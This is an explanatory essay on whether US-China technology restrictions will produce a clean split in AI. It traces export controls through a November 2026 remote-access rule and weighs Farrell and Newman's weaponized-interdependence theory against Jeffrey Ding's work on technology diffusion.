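# Weaponized interdependence and the scholars who doubt a clean US-China split in AI

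## What a split would mean and why many expect one

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2018 both governments have restricted more and more of the technology that moves between them. Many officials, investors and analysts expect this to end in separate American and Chinese AI systems, each with its own chips, models, researchers and customers. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made an early forecast of this kind in 2018, predicting that the internet would divide into Chinese-led and American-led parts.

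It is an open question whether the split will be clean, leaving two AI systems that could each keep running and improving if all exchange between them stopped. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman doubt it because the two countries share economic networks that neither can quickly leave and that each can use to spy on or coerce the other, a practice they call weaponized interdependence. Jeffrey Ding, who studies how earlier technologies changed the balance of power, argues that countries grow strong by spreading a technology through their whole economy, so keeping a rival away from the newest invention matters less. Other analysts measure the ties in supply chains, talent and research, and find that many still hold.

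### The layers of AI production

AI production runs through several layers, from mines to end users. Governments can cut ties at any layer, and a cut looks different at each.

| Layer | What it supplies | What separation would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals and materials | Rare earths, gallium, pure chemicals, silicon wafers | Each side refines its own, including the metals that China now refines for most of the world |
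| Chipmaking equipment | Machines that print circuits on silicon and inspect the result | Chinese factories make advanced chips without Dutch, Japanese or American machines |
| Chips | Processors for AI, and the fast memory beside them | Chinese developers use only chips that Chinese firms design and Chinese factories make |
| Data centres | Buildings, power, cooling and networks | No Chinese firm rents American chips in any country, and American operators buy no Chinese electrical equipment |
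| Models | Trained AI systems | Neither side builds on the other's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run |
| Researchers | Skilled people and published ideas | Students, staff and papers stop crossing between the two countries |
| Users | Firms, governments and private persons | Every customer, in third countries too, buys from one system only |

The chip layer gets most of the attention. A government can count and withhold compute, the processing power of the chips used to train and run AI models, much more easily than it can ideas. A data centre will go on working for years after its last delivery of chips. But better models usually need more and better chips, and making those takes new machines, spare parts and materials. A country that lost its imports might therefore see little change in its AI services at first and fall behind later.

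### Less trade, less dependence and a clean split

Decoupling means deliberately cutting economic and technological ties between two countries. People use the word for at least three outcomes, and often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The mildest form of split is less trade. Nvidia, the American company whose chips dominate AI training, shipped 678,000 AI accelerators (chips built for training and running AI models) in China in the first half of 2026. That was 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). Some Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without importing them, so the drop does not prove that Chinese developers can do without Nvidia.

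A country becomes less dependent on a supplier when it would lose less if supply stopped. This can happen while trade stays high. A firm that still buys American chips but has tested a Chinese substitute depends less on American chips than it did before. A stockpile also reduces dependence for as long as it lasts.

A clean split requires much more than either. China could have its own chips, models and customers and still not be fully separate if its factories needed one foreign machine that Washington could withhold. The same would be true of the American system if it depended on a metal that only China refines in quantity.

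### From ZTE to the H200

The US government has relied mainly on export controls, which forbid the sale of a technology abroad or require a licence for it. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American firms from selling to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, after finding that the company had lied about how it disciplined staff involved in illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea. Within weeks ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. The department lifted the ban in July, in return for a $1 billion fine and new management.

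Then, in May 2019, the department put Huawei, a far larger telecoms company, on the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply American technology to the foreign organisations on this list. A year later the department extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools or software. As a result, Huawei lost its supplier TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

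On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department widened its export controls from single companies to the whole of China. Exporters needed a licence to send China the most advanced AI chips or the machines for making them. Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just under the limits, so the department lowered the limits in October 2023. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work at full speed, to the controls.

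US policy went back and forth in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips with new controls on the trained parameters of some models. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office.) The administration also stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, in April and allowed them again in the summer. In September the bureau extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. It suspended this Affiliates Rule in November, after the United States and China traded concessions on chips and rare earths.

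The largest step towards more trade came in January 2026. Until then, the US Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that it would refuse any licence to sell China a chip as powerful as Nvidia's H200, a processor for training and running AI models. It now judges such applications case by case, under conditions listed in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American customers' orders. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave. The bureau still presumes that it will refuse licences for Chinese-owned companies operating outside China.

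### The rule of November 2026

Ten months later the bureau restricted a different route, remote access, by issuing an interim final rule, a kind that takes effect before the public has commented on it. The Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (Federal agencies now call AI "Super Intelligence" under an executive order.) The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met cordially in Shenzhen the same day but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls open, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

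The rule's main target is rented compute. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in such a country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them, very few by the standards of a leading AI developer. Linked data centres count as one, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites. Recommender systems,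 such as those run by online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

Under another part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the firm's findings. The rule also affects foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise, and the bureau has now removed some of the ways to show this when the designer is in China or another restricted place. A Chinese company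 that designs its own AI chip will find it harder to have a Taiwanese or Korean factory make it.

In early December 2026 the November rule was in force, with public comment open until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold had until 17 February to get a licence or cut the service. The Affiliates Rule was not in force because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) had postponed it to 10 January 2027. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures if Washington enforced the new rule, as Stanciuc reported in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026). Yet on 24 November, when the rule was five days old, the same ministry extended its suspension of some controls on exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses)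 to the United States until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Both suspensions run for weeks, whereas the earlier American suspension ran for a year.

### Why two systems look likely

The case for a split starts with Beijing, which has begun to refuse American chips that Washington is willing to sell. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing let the chips in slowly. In August, James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) that Washington allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong,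 while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Hong Kong is a convenient place to hold the chips because US export rules count it as part of China, but it lies outside the mainland's customs border.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, so Beijing may not be the only cause. Still, chips were piling up in a warehouse while Chinese firms were short of compute, which is hard to explain unless Beijing puts self-reliance ahead of its companies' immediate needs.

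Chinese suppliers have filled much of the gap. The market research firm IDC put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips at 34% in the first half of 2026 and Huawei's at 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment firm's digest of press coverage, gives more of IDC's figures. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators, 86% more than a year before, in a market of about 2 million. For the first time, accelerators of other designs outsold graphics processors, the type Nvidia makes, by 1.016 million to 991,000. Huawei, Cambricon and the chip arms of Alibaba and Baidu shipped 95% of those other designs, which works out at about 48% of the entire market. Chinese makers of graphics processors add to that share, and the total fits the finding in the title of Li's *China's AI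 chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026).

Forecasters expect the trend to continue. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, described the two companies as set to dominate the country's AI servers, and analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to replace foreign ones almost completely. All these figures count chips or sales, not processing power, on which estimates still put China well behind. Some chips sold under Chinese brands may also have been made abroad. The figures are still strong evidence of the market's direction, since Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in a year while Nvidia's fell by almost half.

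American policy pushes the same way. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend since October 2022 towards wider controls, "albeit in fits and starts". The November rule should speed up the replacement of American chips, because Chinese developers that cannot rent them abroad have to train on whatever they can get at home. SemiAnalysis expects some Chinese laboratories to train at home and keep overseas data centres for running finished models. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis had already counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. Chinese chip designers that lose access to foreign foundries will also have to use domestic ones, which gives those foundries the customers and practice they need to improve.

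Software could then make the separation hard to reverse. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to Huawei's equivalent takes skilled engineers months. Once a company has switched, it has little reason to repeat that work to switch back, even if Washington drops every control. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, used a version of this argument against the controls in May 2025, when he called them a failure that had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own products.

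Washington is meanwhile trying to build a supply chain without China. Pax Silica, a grouping that the State Department launched in December 2025, brings together countries such as Japan, South Korea and Britain to secure everything from minerals to finished AI systems, and it held a summit in Washington in June 2026. In April 2025 China had restricted exports of seven rare earth elements in reply to American tariffs, and factories shut down across the developed world. A truce that October restored the flow, but Japan and some other countries still faced shortages in the summer of 2026. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs and the grouping's architect, indicated in an interview for Seth's *Can the US and its allies break China’s grip on rare earths* (2026) that allies needed no persuading after the restrictions. He describes a plan to reduce dependence, but new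 mines and refineries take years to build, so Pax Silica is for now evidence of intent. If it succeeds, it would supply the layer in which the American side is weakest.

The last part of the case for a split is the pressure on other countries to choose a side. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of full packages of American AI chips, models and applications. The same month China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and Chinese companies let anyone download their open-weight models. Third countries might prefer to buy from both, but Washington is making that harder. The Bureau of Industry and Security will watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the November rule, and it lists import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export control system among the possible penalties. If Indonesia or Brazil wants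 a steady supply of Nvidia chips, it therefore has a reason to keep Chinese developers out of its data centres. If it won't accept that condition, it can turn to Huawei.

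## Farrell and Newman on economic networks as weapons

Washington can press Indonesia or Brazil to choose a side because both want chips that American rules cover. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by Henry Farrell of Johns Hopkins University and Abraham Newman of Georgetown University, traces this kind of power to networks that private firms built for commercial reasons and that governments later learned to exploit.

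### How a network becomes a weapon

The argument starts with banks, manufacturers and internet companies, which build shared networks because a common system costs less than arranging every exchange separately. Newcomers tend to connect to the members that already have the most connections. A payment system also becomes more useful with every user it gains, and its central members learn more than the others, which attracts more partners. Eventually an unusually large share of all exchanges passes through a few hubs, which may be firms, institutions or places.

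By then users find it hard to leave, because anyone who leaves alone loses their connection to everyone who stays. Even a rival hub with a better service therefore has to persuade many users to move at about the same time.

No government needs to have planned these hubs. But each one is in a country, most often the United States, whose government may have authority over it. Weaponized interdependence depends on that authority. A government can use it to collect the information passing through a hub, which is called the panopticon effect after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a few guards could watch every inmate. It can also shut others out of the hub, which is called the chokepoint effect.

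A state also needs laws that let it give orders to the hub, and agencies able to enforce those laws. The European Union has authority over important financial hubs but has rarely exploited them, because it has no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office. Some markets have no hub to control, such as oil, which has too many sellers.

Farrell and Newman expect inequality in global networks to last, whereas the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had expected lopsided ties to even out as others filled the gaps. Keohane and Nye accepted that a country with only one source for an essential import was open to pressure, and that the United States looked at first sight like the world's hub, but they saw several hubs and thought that dependence usually ran both ways. Stuster (2021), in *The New Network Literature*, a review of later work on the theory, thinks Farrell and Newman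 make this older view sound more optimistic than it was, since Keohane defined cooperation as a process that involves conflict. Still, the disagreement about inequality matters for a US-China split, because a country under threat can wait if dependence evens out by itself, but otherwise has to give in, find a way to threaten back, or leave the network.

### Bank messages and the internet

The first test case is the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT), a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that a single New York bank was developing. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT. By 2016 it had become a large hub itself, serving some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carrying over 6.5 billion messages a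 year.

In 1992 SWIFT refused to open its records to an international body that fights money laundering. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 it gave in to the US Treasury, which could issue subpoenas and knew that SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury used the data to trace terrorist financing.

The chokepoint effect followed in 2012, when SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. A US Senate committee had backed sanctions on SWIFT itself if it kept serving them, and the EU had then banned the service. Iran later made reconnection a priority in the talks on its nuclear programme. Farrell and Newman stress that the US and the EU acted together and that neither could easily have acted alone. Events in 2018 complicate this, because SWIFT dropped important Iranian banks when the US threatened it, even though the EU opposed new restrictions on Iran.

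On the internet the United States had only the panopticon effect. Engineers had designed a network without a centre, but about 300 cables came to carry 97% of the traffic between continents, and a few American companies held much of the world's data. The National Security Agency ordered technology companies to hand over records and copied data from the telecoms firms that run the main lines. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, called this a "home game". The United States seldom tried to shut other countries out. It had few legal means of making technology companies cut them off, and successive presidents thought that an open internet served American business and spread democracy.

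The two cases support the claim about laws and agencies, because the same country used its position differently in each network. But Iran, which was cut off from bank messaging, had no comparable hub to use in return, and China is a much harder case.

### Huawei and TSMC

Farrell and Newman's book *Underground Empire* (2023) applies the argument to semiconductors. In his newsletter in autumn 2025, Farrell retold its account of how the first Trump administration targeted Huawei. To cut the company off from TSMC, officials stretched an obscure regulation, the Foreign Direct Product Rule, to cover foreign-made chips. This worked because practically every chip factory uses some American machine or design software. The Biden administration later used the same rule against Russia and to restrict China's purchases of advanced AI chips.

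The book also describes a panopticon effect in chips. In 2021 the Biden administration asked chipmakers such as TSMC to share data on inventories, demand and deliveries. The request was formally voluntary, but the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that she would compel them if they refused. The data would also have given Washington a close view of TSMC's customers.

Farrell mentions evidence that the 2019 article had some influence on officials in the first Trump administration. If so, they seem to have paid less attention to its concluding warning that the targets would respond.

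### Chained globalization and recoupling

Farrell and Newman (2020), in *Chained to Globalization*, applied the theory to talk of a new Cold War. They wrote that "there is today no way to split the world into competing blocs". The Western and Soviet economies had few points of contact, but the American and Chinese economies rely on the same financial systems, supply chains and information networks. Farrell and Newman call this chained globalization, in which rivals can hurt each other through ties they cannot break. They thought that Washington could remove Chinese suppliers from its weapons programmes, but that doing the same with consumer goods would overturn whole industries and raise prices sharply. In their view, only total war could bring back separate national economies.

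A few months later, in *The Folly of Decoupling From China*, Farrell and Newman (2020) added that governments do not know which ties they can safely cut. In April 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned Rusal, a Russian aluminium company, without realising that European carmakers needed one of its specialised products, and later had to lift the sanctions. Farrell and Newman proposed "recoupling" instead, which would keep most ties. Officials would map supply chains, find the few firms whose loss would do wide damage, and arrange other suppliers wherever a hostile government could control one of those firms. They admitted that companies would not pay for spare suppliers unless governments made them, and that customers would bear the cost.

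These arguments are strongest for whole economies. A split in AI alone might be possible even if a complete economic separation is not, because a government could separate its AI chips while still trading in clothes and soybeans. In the same essay, Farrell and Newman predicted that cutting off Huawei would make China redouble its efforts to develop advanced chips, and would probably lead it to shut the United States out of China's innovation system.

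### When coercion drives a country out

The 2019 article was already less certain that the ties would hold. Farrell and Newman wrote that states stay in a network only while they gain more than they lose from it, and that "global supply chains may unravel" as governments weaponize them more. They noted that the American ban on ZTE seemed to have made Beijing reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. They thought the United States had most to fear from its own allies leaving, since European states already control some hubs and could build others.

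A calculation with invented numbers shows how a country can stay in a shared network for years and then leave. Suppose the network is worth 100 to the country, the country would lose 200 if it were cut off, and a separate system would be worth 60 after the cost of building it.

| Risk of a cut-off | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 − 20 = 80 | 60 | Stay |
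| 20% | 100 − 40 = 60 | 60 | Either |
| 30% | 100 − 60 = 40 | 60 | Leave |

The threat changes from row to row, while the network stays equally useful. A government can therefore keep its rivals in the network only if it rarely uses its chokepoint.

The country can also stay in the network while preparing for a cut-off. Suppose that stockpiles and a domestic substitute cost 5 to maintain and halve the loss from a cut-off to 100. At a 30% risk of a cut-off, staying is then worth 65 (100 − 30 − 5), slightly more than leaving. A Chinese company that buys some Nvidia chips while it tests Huawei's is doing something similar.

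Once a country has left, it may not come back. If construction accounted for 30 of the separate system's cost, the finished system is worth 90 from then on, and the country gains by returning only if the risk of a cut-off falls below 5%. Real governments don't know these probabilities. A separate system also gains value if other countries join it.

Coercion is more likely to drive China out of the American chip market than out of the shared payment system. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2021) points out that users find it hardest to leave a service when its value depends on how many others use it. SWIFT is such a service, and Stuster notes that Russia and China have had little success with alternatives to it. A chip, though, works just as well if nobody abroad buys the same one. The software around it does improve with more users, but China is large enough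 to supply many of those users itself.

### Chips for rare earths

By 2025 China had a chokepoint of its own. Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint, and that the United States and China both have chokepoints. Nvidia holds more than 85% of the market for AI chips, and China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths.

When the Biden administration tightened its chip controls in December 2024, Beijing immediately banned exports of several metals to the United States, according to Liu (2025) in *China's Long Economic War*. Its controls on seven rare earths followed in April 2025. That summer, Washington again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 and American chip-design software, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals, according to Lind and Mastanduno (2025) in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of export controls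 in the Cold War and today.

In *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell and Newman (2025) treated a "framework deal" that Washington announced in June as a turning point, because the United States was softening its own threats to keep rivals from crippling parts of its economy.

The truce broke down that autumn. After Washington extended its restrictions to the affiliates of listed companies, Beijing added five more rare earths and a range of processing technologies to its controls. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad, so a foreign company might need a Chinese licence to sell a product containing rare earths processed in China. Farrell saw this claim as a deliberate copy of the rule Washington had used against Huawei. Licence applicants had to reveal a great deal about their business, which gave Beijing a panopticon effect as well. The Signal's *An age of coercion* (2026) reports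 that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China had "pointed a bazooka" at the free world's supply chains.

Both governments then de-escalated. *Weaponizing Interdependence*, an essay from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concludes that Beijing got Washington to reduce its tariffs and narrow some proposed export restrictions. China's leverage came not only from rare earths but also from its decision to stop buying American soybeans and other goods.

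The bargain weakened but lasted through 2026, even after the November rule on rented computing power. Each government now extends its restraint only a few weeks at a time.

These events fit the theory well. In 2019 Farrell and Newman wrote that targets might "turn network effects back on their more powerful adversaries", and China later did so. Fear of retaliation also restrained each side's harshest measures, but it did not stop either side from reducing its exposure to the other. China has got further because it already has chips it can use in place of Nvidia's, while the United States is still waiting for mines and refineries outside China.

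Dependence became more mutual, as Keohane and Nye expected, but this took deliberate Chinese policy and has resulted in more coercion.

### From "no way to split" to rival stacks

In *Count the Costs of Cutting Technological Ties with China*, published in January 2025, Farrell still called severing these ties an "impossible task". By August he and Newman warned that other countries were building "technological stacks" that might appeal to the world more than America's. A stack is a set of technologies that work together, so a country that adopts one part has reason to adopt the rest. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Farrell quotes their forecast that China will probably leap ahead in energy technology and pull other countries into its orbit. American warnings about dependence on China will not impress governments that have watched Washington exploit their dependence on the United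 States.

Two stacks can compete for customers and still depend on each other's parts, so this is not yet a prediction of a clean split. In the autumn of 2025 Farrell described the two countries as being in "a much more delicate stage of mutual interdependence". In 2020 he and Newman had emphasised the ties that no government could break, but in 2025 they warned that third countries might move towards Chinese technology and that American policy was helping to push them there.

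### Does the weapon work?

Controlling a chokepoint does not guarantee that a state will get its way. Drezner, who edited the 2021 volume with Farrell and Newman, wrote that weaponized interdependence "merely increases the probability of coercion being attempted". Russia got uneven results from its gas pipelines, and China weakened its own position in the long run by withholding rare earths from Japan in 2010. Stuster reports that another contributor, Bruce Jentleson, complained that the theory focuses on measuring power and too little on results.

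The strongest evidence against this is from 2025, when China won concessions from a stronger opponent. China may still lose buyers as a result, as it did after 2010. One in three members surveyed by the EU's chamber of commerce in China after the October controls was looking to move its sourcing elsewhere, according to The Signal.

Drezner also worries that analysts now call almost any economic pressure "weaponized". The term does fit China's use of rare earths, because Beijing claimed a say over trade between foreign companies in goods made outside China, and the theory describes that kind of reach along a supply chain. Having only one supplier of a metal is an older kind of vulnerability and would not qualify by itself.

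The historian Harold James, another contributor, thinks that a dominant power now weakens itself by using its hubs too often. Stuster replies that rivals would build alternatives anyway, because they can see what the hub's owner could do to them. This may be true of the Chinese government, but Chinese companies kept buying Nvidia's chips while they could, and had little reason to go to the trouble of switching to Huawei until American controls made the supply of Nvidia's chips unreliable.

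Lind and Mastanduno base their doubts on CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Its list of restricted goods kept growing, and in the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Restricted technology also leaked, and the Pentagon calculated that Soviet theft and smuggling had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 within about a decade. CoCom also caused disputes among the allies, above all when Washington tried to stop European firms from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. Lind and Mastanduno see all three problems returning and conclude that chokepoints work best in the short term, before the target adapts.

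Farrell and Newman could accept most of this, since they expected targets to adapt. The American position in chips is also stronger than CoCom's ever was, because almost every chip factory in the world depends on American tools or software. Some leaks can also be closed. The November 2026 rule mainly targets one that Lind and Mastanduno describe, the renting of American chips through cloud companies.

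A short-term advantage might also be enough. Farrell argued in August 2025 that the Biden administration had bet on this. Its officials thought that AI might soon be able to improve itself, and that the country that got there first would have little need for the leverage it had used up. Farrell doubted that such AI was close, but AI has advanced so quickly since then that the bet now looks better.

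Lind and Mastanduno find that the Soviet Union obtained much of the technology it wanted, but that its factories could not absorb it or spread it through the economy. This was a worse problem for the Soviet Union than CoCom's restrictions, so CoCom's history does not settle how much a chokepoint can achieve. Chinese companies have been far better at absorbing and spreading technology.

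## Jeffrey Ding on the spread of technology through an economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a new technology makes a country powerful mainly through diffusion, its spread through the economy after its invention. He considers a failure to spread technology a decisive weakness. The Soviet Union is an extreme example, because it obtained foreign technology but could not spread it. In an interview with Kuo (2025), *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, Ding explained the idea using his home town, Iowa City. He said a leading country needs good channels between its Silicon Valleys and its Iowa Cities more than it needs the most brilliant Silicon Valley.

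### Leading sectors and general-purpose technologies

Ding criticizes an older theory that countries become rich and powerful by dominating new, fast-growing industries, called leading sectors, early on. The theory treats a country almost like a firm with a new product, Ding told The Wire China, a business magazine. For a few years the country exports something nobody else can make and reinvests the unusually high profits, until other countries learn to make it too.

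Ding thinks this misses how the most important technologies work. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving, has uses in many industries, and reaches its full effect only after other technologies have changed to fit it. Electric light came early, but the larger productivity gains came when factories electrified, about four decades after the first dynamo.

| | Leading sectors | General-purpose technologies |
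|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Early, while few countries can make the product | Decades later, after many industries have adapted |
| What gives the advantage | Inventing and selling first | Adopting more widely than rivals |
| How many industries gain | A few new ones | Most of the economy |
| Which institutions help | Elite research, and close networks of firms in the key industries | Schools, training and professional bodies that produce many competent engineers |

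Ding calls the institutions in the last column skill infrastructure.

Adoption can matter more than invention. Suppose a technology raises output by 10% wherever firms use it. The inventing country spreads it to 20% of its economy and gains 2%. Another country starts later but reaches 60% and gains 6%. Even if the inventor had a ten-year head start, the second country would make up all the lost output within five years of adopting the technology. The inventor could stay ahead only by spreading the technology further, finding a version three times as useful, or using those ten years to gain an advantage the other country could not undo.

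In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply by Ding, Daniel Drezner complains that Ding's theory is of little use if nobody can recognise general-purpose technologies in advance. Ding concedes that forecasts are imperfect but points to early signs, such as how many different fields cite a technology's patents. As evidence that AI may qualify, he also cites a study of job advertisements in which machine learning looked more general than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain.

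### Three industrial revolutions

In *The Innovation Fallacy*, Ding (2024) relies on economic historians who found that iron machinery mattered more to Britain's rise between about 1780 and 1840 than cotton and inventions such as the spinning jenny, which the usual story emphasizes. They say this is because many kinds of business adopted iron machinery. Britain's rivals had better higher education for scientists and expert engineers, but Britain had mechanics' institutes, which taught applied mechanics to a much wider public, often in night lectures.

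The United States overtook Britain between 1870 and 1914 without making the world's most sophisticated machines. Its advantage was in machine tools, which cut metal precisely enough to make parts interchangeable, so the owner of a broken rifle could buy a new part instead of a new rifle. American firms used interchangeable parts in products from sewing machines to bicycles. By 1907, American factories had more than twice as much machine power per worker as British or German ones. Technical schools trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, and common standards for screw threads and other components helped the machines spread.

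Germany is a difficult case for the older theory. It had the best chemists in the world, and its firms dominated synthetic dyes, which were clearly a leading sector, yet it did not become the most productive economy. Meanwhile, American universities were turning chemical engineering into a profession with a common language, whose members could work in glass, ceramics, food processing, metals or oil. The United States therefore got more out of chemistry across its economy.

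Japan was ahead in the leading sectors of the late twentieth century, including consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. But it adopted computers more slowly than the United States did, especially in services, and its productivity never grew fast enough for long enough to catch up. Ding attributes this to Japan's shortage of software engineers. The United States trained more of them and also recruited them from abroad.

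David Kang, another of the reviewers in Drezner and colleagues, doubts that computers explain the outcome. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed a much higher income per person to match the American economy. Kang also blames Japan's political unwillingness to reform for its slow growth, which was less than 1% a year from 1990 to 2019. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, since its income per person reached about 85% of the American level in the early 1990s and its total economy 71%. That answers Kang's point about population but not the one about reform. Japan's long stagnation had several causes, and a single case cannot show how much of it came from slow computerisation.

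Ding also used statistics to look beyond the great powers. He compared a broad sample of countries to see whether those that trained software engineers more widely also adopted computers more. This tests whether skills help a technology spread, but not whether that spread decides which great power leads. The theory still depends on a few historical cases for the second claim.

Two more reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, want Ding to specify in advance which institutions count as good skill infrastructure. Otherwise a country's institutions look effective simply because diffusion happened. Ding accepts that he has not done this, and that the form of these institutions has changed from night lectures to computer science degrees. He maintains that their function is still to give many people the engineering knowledge a new technology requires.

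### China's diffusion deficit

Most assessments of China's technological rise count inventions, research spending and top universities. Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, argues that they should give more weight to how well a country spreads technology through its economy. Ding sorted the indicators from global indexes into two groups. The innovation group included the reputation of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. The diffusion group included the links between universities and industry. China ranked around the world's top ten on innovation, but its average rank on diffusion was closer to the forties.

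Ding also reports that China ranked 83rd on an index of access to information technology, 67 places behind the United States. Only 29 Chinese universities employed at least one researcher with at least one paper at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 American ones. Ding set a low bar because he wanted to count the universities that can train an ordinary AI engineer, someone who can adapt an open model to a company's own data and show how it would fit into the work. These figures date from 2024 or earlier, so they describe where the two countries started and give little indication of how far each has spread AI since.

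Ding attributes the deficit partly to income, since richer countries adopt new technology faster. China does well when the government can order a technology and pay for it, as with high-speed rail, or when a consumer app costs almost nothing. A small firm in an inland province, by contrast, has to earn back what it spends on expensive industrial software.

Ding concludes in the book that the United States is better placed to build the skill infrastructure for AI, a view he has held since. In *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (RAND, 2025), he contrasts a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades with the sprint to artificial general intelligence that many national security officials imagine. He told the bank UBS in an interview that the United States has "a much larger margin to fail" and that he would be very surprised if China came to lead.

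Ding is much less happy with American policy. In South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he said the Trump administration's AI plan identifies slow adoption as the main bottleneck, but he thinks the administration's other policies have done far more damage. He compared the plan to treating a sprained ankle while the patient bleeds to death. He worries most about the administration's restrictions on foreign students and cuts to higher education funding, since foreign engineers were one of America's decisive advantages over Japan.

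### What the theory implies for a split

Ding's theory concerns national power and does not predict whether the world will divide into an American and a Chinese AI system, but he objects to trying to cut China off. In *The Innovation Fallacy* he criticises Washington for denying visas to Chinese graduate students and restricting exports of advanced chips. He calls it "unfeasible" to keep AI from China, because no country managed to monopolise the foundational inventions of earlier industrial revolutions. In his reply to Drezner and colleagues, he writes that policymakers who cannot plan decades ahead can at least stop turning away Chinese students, who enlarge America's pool of AI engineers.

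Other critics of the export controls have taken up the argument. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) cites Ding's book to argue that the race the controls are meant to win does not exist. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power, but notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek still released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors by using memory better and training on data generated by other AI.

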